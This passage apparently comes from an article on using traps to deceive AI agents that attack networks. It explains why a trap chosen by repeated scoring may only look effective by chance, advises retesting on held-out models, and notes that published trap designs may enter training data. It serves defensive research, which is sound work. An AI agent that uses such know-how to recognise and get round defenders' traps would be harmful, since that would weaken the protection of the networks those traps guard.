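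Tracebit says that the range now lets it go from an idea to a tested result in minutes, and its engineers change or discard a trap depending on the score. Anyone who tries enough traps this way will eventually find one that appears to work by luck. If an attack normally succeeds half the time and a useless trap gets ten runs, there is about a 5% chance that the attack succeeds in no more than two of them, which would look like a strong effect. With 20 useless traps, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 68%.

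The remedy is to test the winning trap again from scratch, preferably on models and networks that were not used to choose it. Roh and colleagues did something similar when they designed a defence on 40 applications and then built 20 new ones to test it. Pasquini and colleagues, who revise their traps using feedback from the attacking agents, also tested their method for identifying models on harnesses or tasks left out of the samples.

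Even careful test results will go out of date. Tracebit expects its published research to appear in new models' training data before long, and has already found more capable models harder to deceive. Defenders should therefore repeat at least the test condition with both traps and a warning whenever a much stronger model comes out, and should keep the exact wording and placement of their own traps private.
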